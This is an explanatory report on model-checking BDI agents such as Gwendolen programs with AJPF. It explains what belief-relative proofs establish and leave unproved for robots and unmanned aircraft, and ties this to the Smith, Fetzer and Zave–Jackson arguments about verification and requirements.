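# Proofs that an autonomous agent decides correctly given its beliefs, and what they leave unproved

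## What is a BDI agent, and how is one model-checked?

A BDI agent is a computer program that chooses its actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Engineers use such programs to make high-level choices for some robots, vehicles and satellites, such as whether a rover should recharge or visit one more waypoint, or whether a car should join a convoy. The program is small and its inputs are yes-or-no statements, so a tool called a model checker can go through everything the program could do and prove that it always chooses as its designers require, given what it believes. The proof does not cover the sensors that supply the beliefs, or the controllers and motors that carry out the choices.

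"Autonomous" has a fairly narrow meaning in this field. In *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, Dennis and Fisher use it for a system that makes its own decisions and acts on them without direct human intervention. They distinguish this from adaptation. A legged robot that walks in a straight line and takes shorter steps on ice is adapting, but they would call it autonomous only if it could also leave that line to examine something of interest. They also distinguish verification, which checks an artefact against its specification, from validation, which checks that the artefact meets the real need behind the specification. Model checking an agent is verification against a specification of the agent's decisions.

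### The layers of an autonomous system

Many autonomous systems are built in layers, and *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes these layers and the kind of analysis that suits each. The bottom layer is the hardware (sensors, actuators, propulsion), which engineers test in real environments. The middle layer is continuous control, the feedback loops and neural networks that keep adjusting speed, heading or grip. Engineers usually check it with mathematical analysis and simulation. The top layer is the agent, which makes the occasional, discontinuous choices. In an unmanned aircraft, for example, the autopilot can fly to a given destination, and the agent decides what to do when the aircraft needs a different destination or something has gone wrong.

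An abstraction engine translates between the control layer, which works in real numbers, and the agent, which works in discrete statements. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of position. The control system stores exact coordinates, while the agent may only need to know whether the vehicle is within reasonable bounds of where it should be. The abstraction engine compares the coordinates with the bounds and passes the agent a percept, a discrete statement such as "in position" or "obstacle". It also turns the agent's decisions, such as "stop", into commands that the control system can execute.

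*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) leaves executive decisions to a BDI agent and uses neural networks only for narrower tasks, such as classifying images. An image classifier may therefore determine whether the agent receives the percept "obstacle".

The agent proof covers only the top layer, from the percepts the agent receives to the commands it sends. This limit is partly practical, because the continuous layers have a huge and possibly infinite range of states, while the agent has discrete states that a computer can enumerate.

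### Beliefs, goals, plans and intentions

The BDI approach grew out of work on practical reasoning in the 1980s and 1990s and has produced a large family of programming languages. An early one, AgentSpeak, led to Jason, which was the basis for Gwendolen. Most of the proofs covered in this report use Gwendolen.

Beliefs are the agent's stored information about itself, other agents and its surroundings. Under the standard definition, this information may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are the agent's long-term goals. Intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing and has adopted a plan for. A programmer writes the initial beliefs, initial goals and a library of plans, and the intentions form as the program runs. These terms all refer to data structures, and the method does not depend on whether the program has a mind.

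Fisher and colleagues give an everyday example of a plan. If the agent has the goal "eat" and believes that it has money but no food, it adopts the goal of going to the shop, buys food, adopts the goal of going home, eats, and adds "eaten" to its beliefs. The program records this last belief itself, for later use, without first checking a sensor.

An agent runs in a loop, its reasoning cycle. Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2026), in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, write out a general version:

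1. The agent reads its current percepts.
2. It compares them with its beliefs. A percept that is not yet in the store goes in as a new belief, a belief that the agent no longer perceives comes out, and each change creates an event.
3. It picks an event, looks for plans that respond to that kind of event, discards those whose conditions do not hold, and adopts one of the rest. It then picks an intention and takes the next step from it.
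4. It executes the resulting action and starts again.

Gwendolen's own cycle is more detailed, with six stages, but has the same elements. Step 2 matters most for what follows because the agent adopts a percept as a belief when it arrives, without testing whether it is true.

### How to read a Gwendolen plan

Dennis (2024), in *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024*, teaches the language with a robot that searches a grid for rubble. (MCAPL, short for Model Checking Agent Programming Languages, is the software suite that contains Gwendolen and its model checker.) One of the robot's plans is a single line:

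```
+rubble(X, Y) : {B at(X, Y)} <- lift_rubble;
```

The part before the colon is the trigger. The plus sign means that the agent has just acquired a belief, here that there is rubble at square (X, Y). The part in braces is the guard, a condition on the agent's own state, which here requires the agent to believe it is at that square. The part after the arrow is the body, which lists what to do. So when the agent comes to believe there is rubble at the square where it believes itself to be, it issues the action `lift_rubble`. Capital letters are variables. A minus sign marks the removal of a belief, an exclamation mark marks a goal, `~` means "not", and the guard `{True}` always passes.

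A longer plan tells us more about how goals work:

```
+!holding(rubble) [achieve] :
    {B possible_rubble(X, Y), ~B no_rubble(X, Y)} <- move_to(X, Y);
```

The robot starts with three beliefs, that there may be rubble at (1, 1), at (3, 3) and at (5, 5). Once it has the goal of holding rubble, it moves to a square where it believes there may be some and does not already believe there is none. Because the goal is labelled `achieve`, the interpreter then checks whether `holding(rubble)` is in the belief store, and looks for a plan again if it is not. With the label `perform`, the agent would run the plan once and drop the goal whatever the result. An achieve goal therefore ends when the agent believes that it has succeeded. If a faulty gripper sensor reported "holding" at the first square, the robot would stop searching with its gripper empty, even though the program had worked as written.

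A companion plan supplies the `no_rubble` beliefs:

```
+at(X, Y) : {~B rubble(X, Y)} <- +no_rubble(X, Y);
```

When the robot arrives at a square and does not believe there is rubble there, it records that there is none. The software in *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) uses separate kinds of negation for not believing there is rubble and believing there is none. The plan infers the second from the first, which is harmless if the camera works, but a robot with a dead camera would go through the grid recording every square as clear.

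### A logic for what the agent believes and does

Proving something about such a program requires an exact way to state it. The starting point is temporal logic, which describes how the truth of statements changes along a run, the sequence of states a program passes through. □p means that p is true at every moment from now on, and ◇p means that p is true at some moment, now or later. So □¬collision means that no collision ever happens, and ◇home means that the robot eventually gets home, with no limit on how long it takes.

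AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), the model checker for Gwendolen, adds operators that look into the agent. As Dennis and colleagues (2018) define them, for an agent *ag* and a simple statement *f*:

| Formula | True when |
|---|---|
| B*ag* f | f follows from what *ag* has stored |
| G*ag* f | f is among the goals of *ag* |
| I*ag* f | f is among the goals of *ag*, and *ag* has selected a plan for it |
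| A*ag* f | the last action that changed the environment was f, and *ag* took it |
| P(f) | f is a percept that currently holds in the environment |

These combine with "and", "or", "not" and the temporal operators. One formula in the same work concerns a search-and-rescue robot:

B found_human → ◇(B is_free ∨ I make_free)

If the robot believes it has found a trapped human, then eventually it either believes the human is free or intends to free them.

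To evaluate B f, the checker uses the language's interpreter to test whether f follows from the agent's stored beliefs. Either f is in the store or the interpreter derives it with a rule. In one version of the rubble program, `square_to_check(X, Y)` follows whenever `possible_rubble(X, Y)` is in the store and `no_rubble(X, Y)` is not, so the agent can believe that a square needs checking without storing that statement. In both cases the result depends only on the program's memory, so B means less than the everyday word "believes" suggests. If two robots have identical stores, B obstacle has the same truth value for both, even if one is facing a wall and the other is in an open field.

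When AJPF checks an agent, the "environment" is Java code that stands in for the real surroundings, so P(f) is a statement about that code rather than the world.

The operator B is also simpler than belief in the theoretical literature on BDI, where belief has its own modal logic and an agent can have beliefs about its beliefs. In AJPF, the statement inside B must be atomic, so B cannot be nested.

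### How AJPF goes through every run

Ordinary model checking works on a model, a simplified description of the system that somebody has to write and that may differ from the system. AJPF does program model checking, which works on the program that will run. It is built on Java PathFinder, a modified Java virtual machine from NASA that can save the state of a running program, return to it, and continue in a different way. Gwendolen's interpreter is a Java program, so AJPF runs the interpreter, with the agent inside it, on this virtual machine. Luckcuck and colleagues point out that the checking happens offline, so it does not slow the deployed agent. Dennis and colleagues report that program model checkers are typically much slower than ordinary ones, so the engineer has to wait longer for a result.

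AJPF negates the property and searches for a run that satisfies the negation. If it finds one, it returns that run as a counterexample, which the programmer can replay. If it exhausts all the runs without finding one, the property holds. The manual prints the output for a team of two robots, a lifter and a medic, where the property is that the medic never believes the statement `bad`. AJPF generated 2,055 states in 14 seconds and reported "no errors detected".

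BDI languages generally contain no randomness of their own, so a single agent that receives a fixed sequence of percepts does the same thing every time. Runs can differ when several agents share a system, because the agents may act in different orders. For an agent on its own, the variation has to come from what it perceives, and the engineer supplies it deliberately. In the manual, Dennis describes how the engineer lists every percept (and every message from other agents) that can affect the program, then writes an environment that decides at random whether the agent receives each percept.

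An ordinary execution would pick one value at random at each draw, but AJPF explores both. It follows one value until the execution ends or reaches a state it has met before, then returns to the draw and follows the other. AJPF therefore checks every possible combination of "random percepts" rather than a sample. Two percepts give four combinations at each draw and ten give 1,024. These combinations multiply over successive draws, although the checker saves work whenever two paths lead to the same state. Engineers sometimes shrink the search by ruling out combinations that they assume will never occur, but the result then depends on that assumption.

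This kind of environment does not model physics. A car agent may command acceleration forever and never receive the percept that it has reached the speed limit, because nothing in the code links the command to the percept. This is intentional, because it makes the proof hold whatever the agent perceives.

By default, the environment draws new percepts only after the agent has acted, so the checker skips changes that arrive while the agent is deliberating. Dennis considers this comparatively safe as long as deliberation is fast compared with action and with change in the world. The search also finishes only if the program has finitely many distinct states. If an agent kept adding new beliefs without limit, AJPF would follow an endless branch until the user stopped the run.

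### The obstacle and the path

The smallest useful example comes from Dennis, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*. An agent has two plans: if you believe there is an obstacle, stop; if you believe there is a path, follow it. The property to prove is that if the agent believes there is an obstacle, it will try to stop. In symbols one can write it as

□(B obstacle → ◇A stop)

where A stop means that the agent has issued the command. With two percepts there are four situations, and what the agent does in them depends on which plan takes priority:

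| Percepts | "Stop" has priority | "Follow" has priority |
|---|---|---|
| none | no plan applies | no plan applies |
| obstacle | stops | stops |
| path | follows | follows |
| obstacle and path | stops | follows |

The two versions of the program differ only in the last row, where both plans apply. There, the version that puts following first drives on towards something it believes to be an obstacle. A tester who tried an obstacle alone and then a path alone would see correct behaviour both times. AJPF checks every combination, so its search includes the fourth case. Dennis reports that the method typically finds errors of this kind, where a programmer has thought about each event separately and has not specified, or has wrongly specified, what happens when several occur together.

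The counterexample also shows how little ◇ requires. Suppose the faulty agent decides afresh after every action. It might meet an obstacle on a path, follow the path, then receive "obstacle" alone, and stop. That run satisfies the formula, since the agent did stop eventually. But if both percepts arrive at every draw, the agent follows the path forever, which refutes the property. AJPF finds this run because it explores every sequence of percepts.

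With the priorities in the right order, the property holds in all four rows, and the proof is complete. No step of the proof checks whether the world contains obstacles that never produce the percept "obstacle".

### The tools in 2025 and 2026

AJPF and Gwendolen are working research software with a small community. The MCAPL Project distributes them as open source, along with a variant of Gwendolen for hybrid systems, another for ethical reasoning, and an implementation of GOAL, a separate BDI language. The 2024 release requires Java 8, released in 2014, because its bundled copy of Java PathFinder does not work with later versions.

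A recent application shows what one can do with them. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, put a Gwendolen agent on a four-wheeled inspection robot for nuclear sites. The robot navigates with standard, unverified software. The agent watches over it and has one job, which is to stop the robot when an obstacle comes within five centimetres. Its entire program is one plan:

```
+too_close: {True} <- stop_moving, +stopped;
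```

Java code outside the agent reads the laser scanner and supplies the percept `too_close` when the shortest reading falls below the threshold. With AJPF the team proved □(B too_close → ◇B stopped), which means that whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped.

The plan adds the belief `stopped` immediately after issuing the command, much as the hungry agent wrote "eaten", so the formula would hold even if the command never reached the wheels. The code that the paper prints for the proof's environment draws `stopped` at random and does not supply `too_close`. Unless the full environment supplies `too_close`, the agent never believes that it is too close, and the implication is true only because its condition never arises. The evidence that the robot stops for obstacles comes from laboratory tests, where it did so in every trial.

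The original requirement was that the robot stop *immediately*. AJPF cannot express deadlines, or even "at the next step", so Benjumea and colleagues had to weaken this to "eventually", and they name real-time checking as future work. AJPF does not calculate probabilities either, but it can export the state space of an agent program to Prism, a model checker that does. In the manual's example, a robot searches a nine-square grid for a person who moves at random, and Prism calculates a chance of about 35 per cent that the robot ever checks the last square.

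In a paper posted in 2026, the full version of a 2020 conference abstract, Bordini and colleagues criticise plans that respond to a change of belief but belong to no goal. They argue that the purpose of such a plan exists only in the designer's mind. They propose that every plan should serve an explicit goal, with its reactions to events written inside it, and they have built this into the BDI languages Jason and ASTRA, but not into Gwendolen. The nuclear robot's only plan is of the kind they criticise, because it responds to `too_close` and has no goal attached. The operator G therefore has nothing to refer to in that agent, and a proof can connect the agent's beliefs with its actions but not with any goal.

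## What exactly does the proof say about the agent?

The team that built the nuclear inspection robot needed it to stop, and proved that its agent eventually believes it has stopped. The method makes the same substitution of a belief for a fact everywhere. Engineers who verify ordinary software usually want safety properties (something bad never happens) and liveness properties (something good eventually happens). Dennis and colleagues replace both with properties of the agent's memory:

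| | About the world | About the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | □¬bad | □B¬bad |
| Liveness | ◇good | ◇B good |

Fisher, Dennis and Webster separate the question of whether the system makes only correct choices given what it believes from the question of how accurate its beliefs are. Their article deals with the first. In the lecture slides *Verifiable Autonomy*, Fisher (2015) says more briefly that the proof covers what the system tries to do and why, rather than what it does.

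### Never intending what the agent believes to be harmful

Fisher, Dennis and Webster also give a rule that connects beliefs with intentions. For any goal φ,

B(φ → ◇bad) → ¬Iφ

If the agent believes that achieving φ eventually leads to something bad, it does not intend φ. For example, a car agent that believes overtaking now would end in a collision must not adopt a plan for overtaking.

The rule is derived from the requirement that the agent believe nothing bad will happen. We can fill in the steps using the standard logic of belief, in which an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Suppose the agent believes that nothing bad will ever happen, and also that φ would lead to something bad if it ever came about. It must then believe that φ will never come about. If it intended φ, it would be pursuing a goal that it believes it will never reach.

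The rule applies only when the agent has a belief about consequences. An agent with no beliefs about the consequences of overtaking can intend to overtake without breaking the rule, so a programmer could make a reckless agent comply by deleting its beliefs about collisions.

AJPF also cannot check the rule as it stands, because the statement inside B is not atomic. An engineer would have to replace that statement with an atomic one, such as `unsafe(overtake)`, and could then check □(B unsafe(overtake) → ¬I overtake). The result would depend on whether `unsafe(overtake)` enters the store whenever overtaking is unsafe.

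### Three claims that look alike

Dennis and colleagues write the new safety property as □B¬bad and explain it as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". Those words describe a different formula, □¬B bad. The mismatch is in both the preprint and the journal article. It is easy to miss, but moving the "not" changes what the agent must have in its store:

- □¬bad means that nothing bad happens.
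- □B¬bad means that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. This belief must be in the store, or follow from it, at every moment.
- □¬B bad means that the agent never believes that something bad is happening. An empty store is enough.

(A footnote in both versions offers a fourth formula, B□¬bad, for agents that can hold beliefs about the future. Agents in AJPF cannot.)

Three simple robots show how far the claims can come apart. Here "bad" is a collision.

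| Robot | Nothing bad happens | Always believes nothing bad is happening | Never believes something bad is happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no sensors and an empty store, and hits a wall | false | false | true |
| Has no sensors, starts with the belief "no collision" and never drops it, and hits a wall | false | true | true |
| Has a faulty bump sensor that gives a false alarm, and never hits anything | true | false | false |

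In the theoretical literature, the second claim implies the third because the usual logic of belief there, KD45, has an axiom that rules out contradictory beliefs. An agent that believes ¬bad therefore cannot also believe bad. A program's belief store is not guaranteed to be consistent in this way.

Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (2014), found a bug in a Gwendolen agent that controlled a simulated unmanned aircraft. The agent received a fuel reading at three points in each mission but deleted the old reading at only two of them. The model checker AJPF found that one reading could stay in the agent's belief store permanently, so the agent could believe two different fuel levels at once and approve a route using the wrong one. The team's flight simulations had not exposed the bug because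 the simulated aircraft always carried enough fuel.

AJPF can express the third claim directly, since the "not" is outside B. For the second, the programmer has to invent a positive statement such as `safe` and check □B safe.

### Satisfying a property for the wrong reason

The third claim is the easiest to satisfy. An agent without sensors never acquires the belief `collision`, so □¬B collision is true of it even if it hits walls. The same can happen in the model checker if the environment never supplies the percept, as may have happened with `too_close` in the nuclear robot's proof.

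Webster and colleagues used the third form for a rule that an aircraft must stay at least 500 feet from others. They verified □¬B separationUnsafe in a test environment that tracked the positions of two aircraft. They say that the agent acquires this belief *only* if the distance is under 500 feet, and conclude that an agent with the property obeys the rule. But that follows only if the agent acquires the belief *whenever* the distance is under 500 feet. Otherwise, an agent that never acquires the belief would satisfy the property even if it broke the rule. The measured distances are better evidence. With the sensor at its full range, the two aircraft came no closer than 1,129 feet in the test environment and 820 feet in a flight simulator.

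The opposite problem arises when the environment can deliver every percept, in any combination. If `collision` is a percept, then on some run AJPF will deliver it, the agent will believe it, and □¬B collision will fail however well the agent chooses. Fisher, Dennis and Webster had this problem with a satellite. They could not show that it always believes it is on its path, □B on_path, because nothing guarantees that it stays there. They verified instead that if the satellite believes it has left the path, it eventually intends to return. Many of the useful results have this conditional form, with a belief as the condition and a decision as the consequence.

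Liveness properties have a different weakness. A program can satisfy ◇B good by writing `good` into its own store, as the nuclear robot does with `stopped`. Dennis and colleagues wrote a search-and-rescue robot that works on a grid of nine squares, and proved that if it never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes it has been at every square. This is the plan for its first move:

```
+!leave : {~B at(X1, Y1), B unchecked(X, Y)} <-
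    +at(X, Y), move_to(X, Y);
```

The robot records that it is at the new square and only then issues the command to go there. The plan for later moves uses the same order. If its wheels were jammed, the robot would still come to believe it had visited all nine squares, and the property would still hold.

A second robot in the same scenario lifts rubble off the people that the first one finds. One version keeps lifting until its sensors report that the area is clear. Dennis and colleagues could not prove that this version eventually believes the human is free, because the report might never come. They proved the weaker property that once the robot believes a human is at some square, it eventually either intends to free them or believes they are free.

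So the theorem about the searching robot is stronger, although the robot has worse grounds for its belief. AJPF can guarantee that a program will add a belief when the program's own code creates it, but such a belief carries no information about the world. Beliefs that depend on a sensor do carry information, but AJPF cannot guarantee that the program will ever acquire them.

### The obstacle agent meets a real obstacle

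The obstacle agent avoids both weaknesses. Its property, □(B obstacle → ◇A stop), has a percept as its condition and a command as its consequence. We can now add what the proof left out, which is whether there really is an obstacle. The agent's beliefs may or may not match the world, and its choice may or may not fit its beliefs:

| | Choice fits the beliefs | Choice does not fit the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
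| **Beliefs match the world** | There is an obstacle. The agent believes so and issues "stop". *Allowed* | There is an obstacle. The agent believes so, never issues "stop" and hits it. *Excluded* |
| **Beliefs are false or missing** | There is an obstacle. The agent has no belief about it, follows the path and hits it. *Allowed* | There is no obstacle. The agent believes there is one, never issues "stop" and comes to no harm. *Excluded* |

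The proof excludes the right-hand column. Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe this as the difference between knowingly choosing a dangerous option, as in the top-right collision, and unknowingly choosing one, as in the bottom-left collision.

The proof allows a harmful outcome, the collision at the bottom left, and excludes a harmless one at the bottom right, where the agent disregards a false alarm. The bottom left also includes the case where the agent stops for an obstacle it wrongly believes is there. Stopping wastes only a few seconds in a corridor, but it could cause an accident on a motorway.

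Even the top-right case guarantees a little less than it appears to, because ◇ ("eventually") sets no deadline. An agent that believes there is an obstacle, hits it and only then issues "stop" still counts as having made a fitting choice.

### When the action is also a belief

In the obstacle property, the right-hand side is at least a command that the agent has sent. Some published properties have a belief there as well. A rule in the UK's Rules of the Air requires two aircraft that are approaching head-on, and in danger of colliding, each to turn right. Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), wrote a Gwendolen agent with 44 plans to stand in for the pilot, and verified this version of the rule:

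□(B objectIsApproaching → B direction(right))

Whenever the agent believes that an object is approaching, it also believes that its own direction is to the right. Neither half of the formula refers to the movement of an aircraft. The plan that deals with an approaching object contains the source of both beliefs (here in the notation of the earlier examples):

```
+!handleObjAppr [perform] : {B normalFlight, B direction(D)} <-
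    -normalFlight,
    lock, -direction(D), +direction(right), unlock,
    +emergencyAvoid, +objectIsApproaching,
    +!pollAgents [perform];
```

`lock` and `unlock` make the agent carry out the steps between them without interruption, and the last line starts a new round of requests for sensor data. The plan has no command to turn. The agent deletes its old direction, writes `direction(right)`, and then writes `objectIsApproaching`. The plan therefore makes the property's consequence true before its condition becomes true.

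Webster and colleagues had no aircraft at this stage. They used Java code to simulate the sensors, the navigation system and air traffic control, and their purpose was to check the agent's decisions. The property can fail, because another plan might overwrite the direction while the object is still approaching. To test this, they planted an error so that avoiding objects no longer took priority over navigating. The agent then turned right to avoid the object and back left to follow its route, and AJPF reported the violation. This choice was wrong given the agent's beliefs, so it belongs in the right-hand column of the table.

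Still, the paper's wording shifts from the belief to the manoeuvre. In a more advanced version, the agent also considers which way the other aircraft intends to turn. The formula for the unmanned aircraft system (UAS) again ends in B direction(right), but the explanation beside it ends with "then the UAS turns right".

Another of their properties has the same structure: if the agent believes it is taxiing, it believes it has clearance to taxi. This property would not be violated if the aircraft rolled onto the taxiway while its agent believed it was parked.

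The 2014 study has a different formula for the head-on rule:

□(B intruderAircraft → ◇B flightPhase(emergencyAvoid))

The formula now requires the agent to believe, eventually, that it has switched to an emergency flight phase. It no longer includes the direction of the turn. Webster and colleagues explain that once the agent selects this phase, a separate planner calculates a route to the right around the intruder, and the flight control system follows it. The conclusion that the aircraft turns right therefore depends on assumptions about the planner and the flight control system. Webster and colleagues use the same formula for two other rules, that the commander must take all possible measures to avoid a collision and that an aircraft must not fly dangerously close to another.

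Elsewhere in that study they show how to write a stronger property. One requirement is that the aircraft change its route when it receives notice of closed airspace. In the weaker version, the agent eventually believes that it has put a diversion into effect, and a plan that simply wrote that belief would satisfy it. The stronger version uses the action operator A. The agent must send the planner a request for a new route, come to believe that it has one, and send a second message to put it into effect. The head-on rule could take a similar form:

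□(B objectIsApproaching → ◇A turn_right)

The plan above changes only the agent's own store, so it would fail this version. An agent that sent the command would pass, even if the aircraft's rudder were jammed.

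## Why verify against beliefs instead of the world?

The researchers who developed this method limited their proofs to the agent's beliefs and commands because the world is difficult to model, and because of what people expect of a human in the same role.

### The case for stopping at beliefs

Engineers have no exact model of the world, so they cannot be certain what a robot's actions will do. Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept that engineers can keep improving a model, but say it will always be an approximation. Dennis and colleagues add that a coarse model may be far from the real system, while a detailed one can combine continuous motion with random events, which makes it very hard to analyse. Checking the agent against every combination of percepts avoids this problem, because the result holds whichever combinations the world produces.

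Assumptions are also easy to miss in a large model. Suppose a team builds one executable model of a car, its controller and the road, and a model checker proves that the car never hits anything. The proof depends on the team's assumptions about such things as how well the tyres grip and how hard other drivers brake. Dennis and colleagues point out that these assumptions end up deep in the code, where the people who rely on the result, and even the modellers, may not notice them. They prefer to prove something narrower about the agent and to write each assumption about the world as a separate logical statement, which other people can examine and reject.

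A hybrid automaton, which combines discrete states with differential equations, is the established way to model a whole system. A heated room, for example, could have the states "heating" and "off". Each state has an equation for how the temperature changes, a condition that must hold while the system is in that state (say, below 22 degrees), and a rule for the starting values when the system enters it. To check the automaton, a tool starts with a range of temperatures and works out every temperature the room could reach while heating. It then takes the temperatures at which the system can switch to "off" and continues the calculation from those in the new state.

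This is manageable for a heater, but Dennis and colleagues explain why it becomes computationally demanding for an agent. The values that can occur in one state depend on those in the state before, so the tool often has to analyse the automaton as a whole. In the class of automata that tools most often handle, conditions can only be linear inequalities joined by "and". An agent's reasoning also uses "or" and chains of inference, which the modeller has to represent as extra states with identical physics. The tool may then split each extra state into one copy for each range of values.

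Modellers often avoid this by leaving out the reasoning and letting the automaton take any action at any time. The tool may then report a collision that results from an action the real agent would never choose. Even a successful proof is about an automaton written to represent the program, whereas AJPF checks the program itself.

The designers' other argument comes from aviation. To certify an aircraft, a manufacturer has to convince a regulator that it has dealt with the relevant risks. Fisher, Dennis and Webster observe that manufacturers usually assume a pilot with appropriate information and capabilities will try to keep the aircraft safe, and rarely examine the pilot's choices further. If an agent replaces the pilot, engineers can use model checking to prove the same assumption about the agent. In many of the cases Dennis and colleagues consider, engineers already trust the control system,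 so the agent is the only part that nobody has examined.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster also consider this a fair standard. They say a person behaves safely if they consider all the information available to them and competently make the decision they think is the safest possible. They would judge an agent the same way, partly to distinguish accidental from deliberate harm.

### Proofs about physical motion

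A proof does not have to stop at an agent's beliefs. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computation with motion. Researchers have used it to verify railway systems, obstacle avoidance for ground robots, and ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft.

Platzer's introductory example is a bouncing ball at height x with velocity v. In the air, x changes at the rate v, and v changes at the rate −g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. When the ball reaches the ground, its velocity jumps from v to −cv, where c is a damping factor between 0 and 1. The claim is that a ball dropped from height H never rises above H or falls below the ground. The proof takes c to be 1 and uses an equation that stays true throughout:

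2gx = 2gH − v²

At the start, x = H and v = 0, so the equation holds. In the air, both sides change at the same rate, 2gv. At a bounce, v becomes −v, which leaves v² unchanged. Since v² is never negative and g is positive, x can never exceed H. The model does not let the ball move below the ground at x = 0. The proof covers infinitely many heights and velocities without listing any of them, so an infinite range of physical states does not by itself rule out a proof.

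The bouncing ball example also weakens the argument about hidden assumptions. Setting c = 1 assumes that the ball always bounces back to the same height, which no real ball does. But this assumption is written into the formula that Platzer proves, where any reader can object to it. The absence of air resistance is easier to overlook, because the equation for v has no term for it. A proof about the physical world can therefore state its assumptions openly, but it can also leave some of them unstated.

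The argument about effort is stronger. Dennis and colleagues grant that an earlier version of KeYmaera could express richer logical conditions than the usual hybrid automata, but they say that its proofs take time and highly skilled users, and that complex decisions are cumbersome to write in its language. These difficulties are a good reason to use one tool for decisions and another for motion, but they do not justify leaving the motion unverified. Their own procedure has a step for adding statements about the environment, and their examples include a car's cruise control.

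### How far the pilot analogy goes

The certification argument depends on the pilot having appropriate information and capabilities, and other people have checked those capabilities. Pilots must pass an eyesight test, learn to read their instruments, and fly with an examiner who can see what the aircraft does. If a candidate turned left towards oncoming traffic, believing it was a right turn, the examiner would not accept that belief as an excuse. Licensing tests perception and control as well as judgement, while good intentions are assumed. A belief-relative proof establishes an equivalent of good intentions, but the agent's perception and control still need to be tested.

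Fisher, Dennis and Webster's standard for people is also easier for an agent to meet. A person partly decides what to look at and can doubt an instrument. A Gwendolen agent receives only the percepts its engineers chose to provide, and it adopts each one as a belief. Unless the programmer writes plans that compare percepts with one another, the agent takes account of all its information just by acting on whatever arrives.

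*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) describes a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The rising moon was reflecting the radar signals. The people who met to assess the threat did not believe the report, because the system was new, international tension was fairly low, and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. An agent in their place, with `attack` as a percept and the verified property □(B attack → ◇A retaliate), would have retaliated, and the proof would still have been valid.

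### Every program proof concerns a model

Smith used the incident to illustrate a limit of all program verification. A program works from a model of the world, and a model always leaves things out. The Thule system's model of the sky left out the moon. A proof of correctness compares the program with a specification written in terms of the same model, so the proof cannot show that the model is inadequate. Smith proposed that computer scientists call what such a proof establishes "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

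Smith warns that designers who cannot predict how people will use a system may come to specify it by its internal actions, such as raising the voltage on a particular line. They would then prove that the system behaves as it behaves, and leave out the effect they wanted, such as launching a missile only if the attack is real. This warning applies directly to belief-relative proofs, because B obstacle and A stop are also internal. They refer to an entry in a program's memory and a command that the program sends.

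The philosopher Fetzer (1988) went further in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, arguing that we can prove things about algorithms, because they are abstract structures, but not about programs running on physical machines, because we can know how a machine behaves only from experience. In the letter *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili and colleagues (1989) called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that Fetzer had attacked a position that verification researchers did not hold. Fetzer replied that the computer scientist Tony Hoare did hold it, and that verification was objectionable only if people pursued it in the false belief that it could guarantee a program's performance. In a later online exchange, Fetzer claimed to have always accepted that verification can exist as a branch of applied mathematics.

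The two sides were closer than their language suggests. As Barwise (1989) explains in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, all applied mathematics proves theorems about a model, and the theorems are useful to the extent that the model fits. Paulson (2025) gives much the same answer in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, using the example of Newton's physics, where we prove theorems about a model, use them to make predictions, and check the predictions.

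Hoare wrote that one can, in principle, deduce the consequences of running a program "in any given environment" from its text. Barwise's article omitted those four words when quoting the sentence, and a reader complained. Barwise replied that "environment" could mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them. Fetzer is right that the consequences can't be proved for the physical surroundings. They can be proved for a model, but the proof is only as useful as the model is accurate. The environment in an AJPF proof is a model written in Java.

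Barwise also separates two tasks that participants in the dispute had treated as one. The first is to prove that a program carries out its algorithm. Barwise thinks such proofs are fairly reliable, because people design computers and understand them well. The second is to show that the whole computer system does its job in the world, which also requires a model of its surroundings and users. Barwise considers modelling these far harder than modelling the computer, or even the solar system.

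A BDI agent raises both problems. AJPF runs the agent's actual program, so Fetzer's objection is only about whether the deployed software and hardware behave as designed, and engineers have good grounds for trusting them. Smith's objection is about the relation between the percept "obstacle" and real obstacles, which model checking the agent provides no evidence about. Nancy Leveson, who signed the letter against Fetzer, later took a position close to Smith's. In a column quoted by egdaylight on a computing blog, she writes that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent, and that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements.

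### From a specification to a requirement

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out what a further argument about the world has to contain in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* reproduces their definitions. The machine is the computer-based system that the engineers will build, and the environment is the part of the real world that matters to the project. A requirement describes how people want the environment to be. Domain knowledge describes how the environment is anyway, whatever the machine does. A specification describes what the machine must do where it meets the environment. The three belong together in one formula, which Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula:

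K, S ⊢ R

Domain knowledge K and specification S must together logically imply requirement R. If a machine meets S and R still fails, either K is false or the deduction is wrong.

We can apply this to the obstacle robot by treating the agent as the machine and the sensors, brakes and abstraction engine as part of the environment. In the table, "obstacle" without a B means there really is an obstacle.

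| Part | Statement | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge about sensing | □(obstacle → ◇B obstacle) | tests of the sensors and abstraction engine |
| Specification of the agent | □(B obstacle → ◇A stop) | AJPF |
| Domain knowledge about control | □(A stop → ◇stationary) | analysis and tests of the brakes |
| Requirement | □(obstacle → ◇stationary) | follows from the other three |

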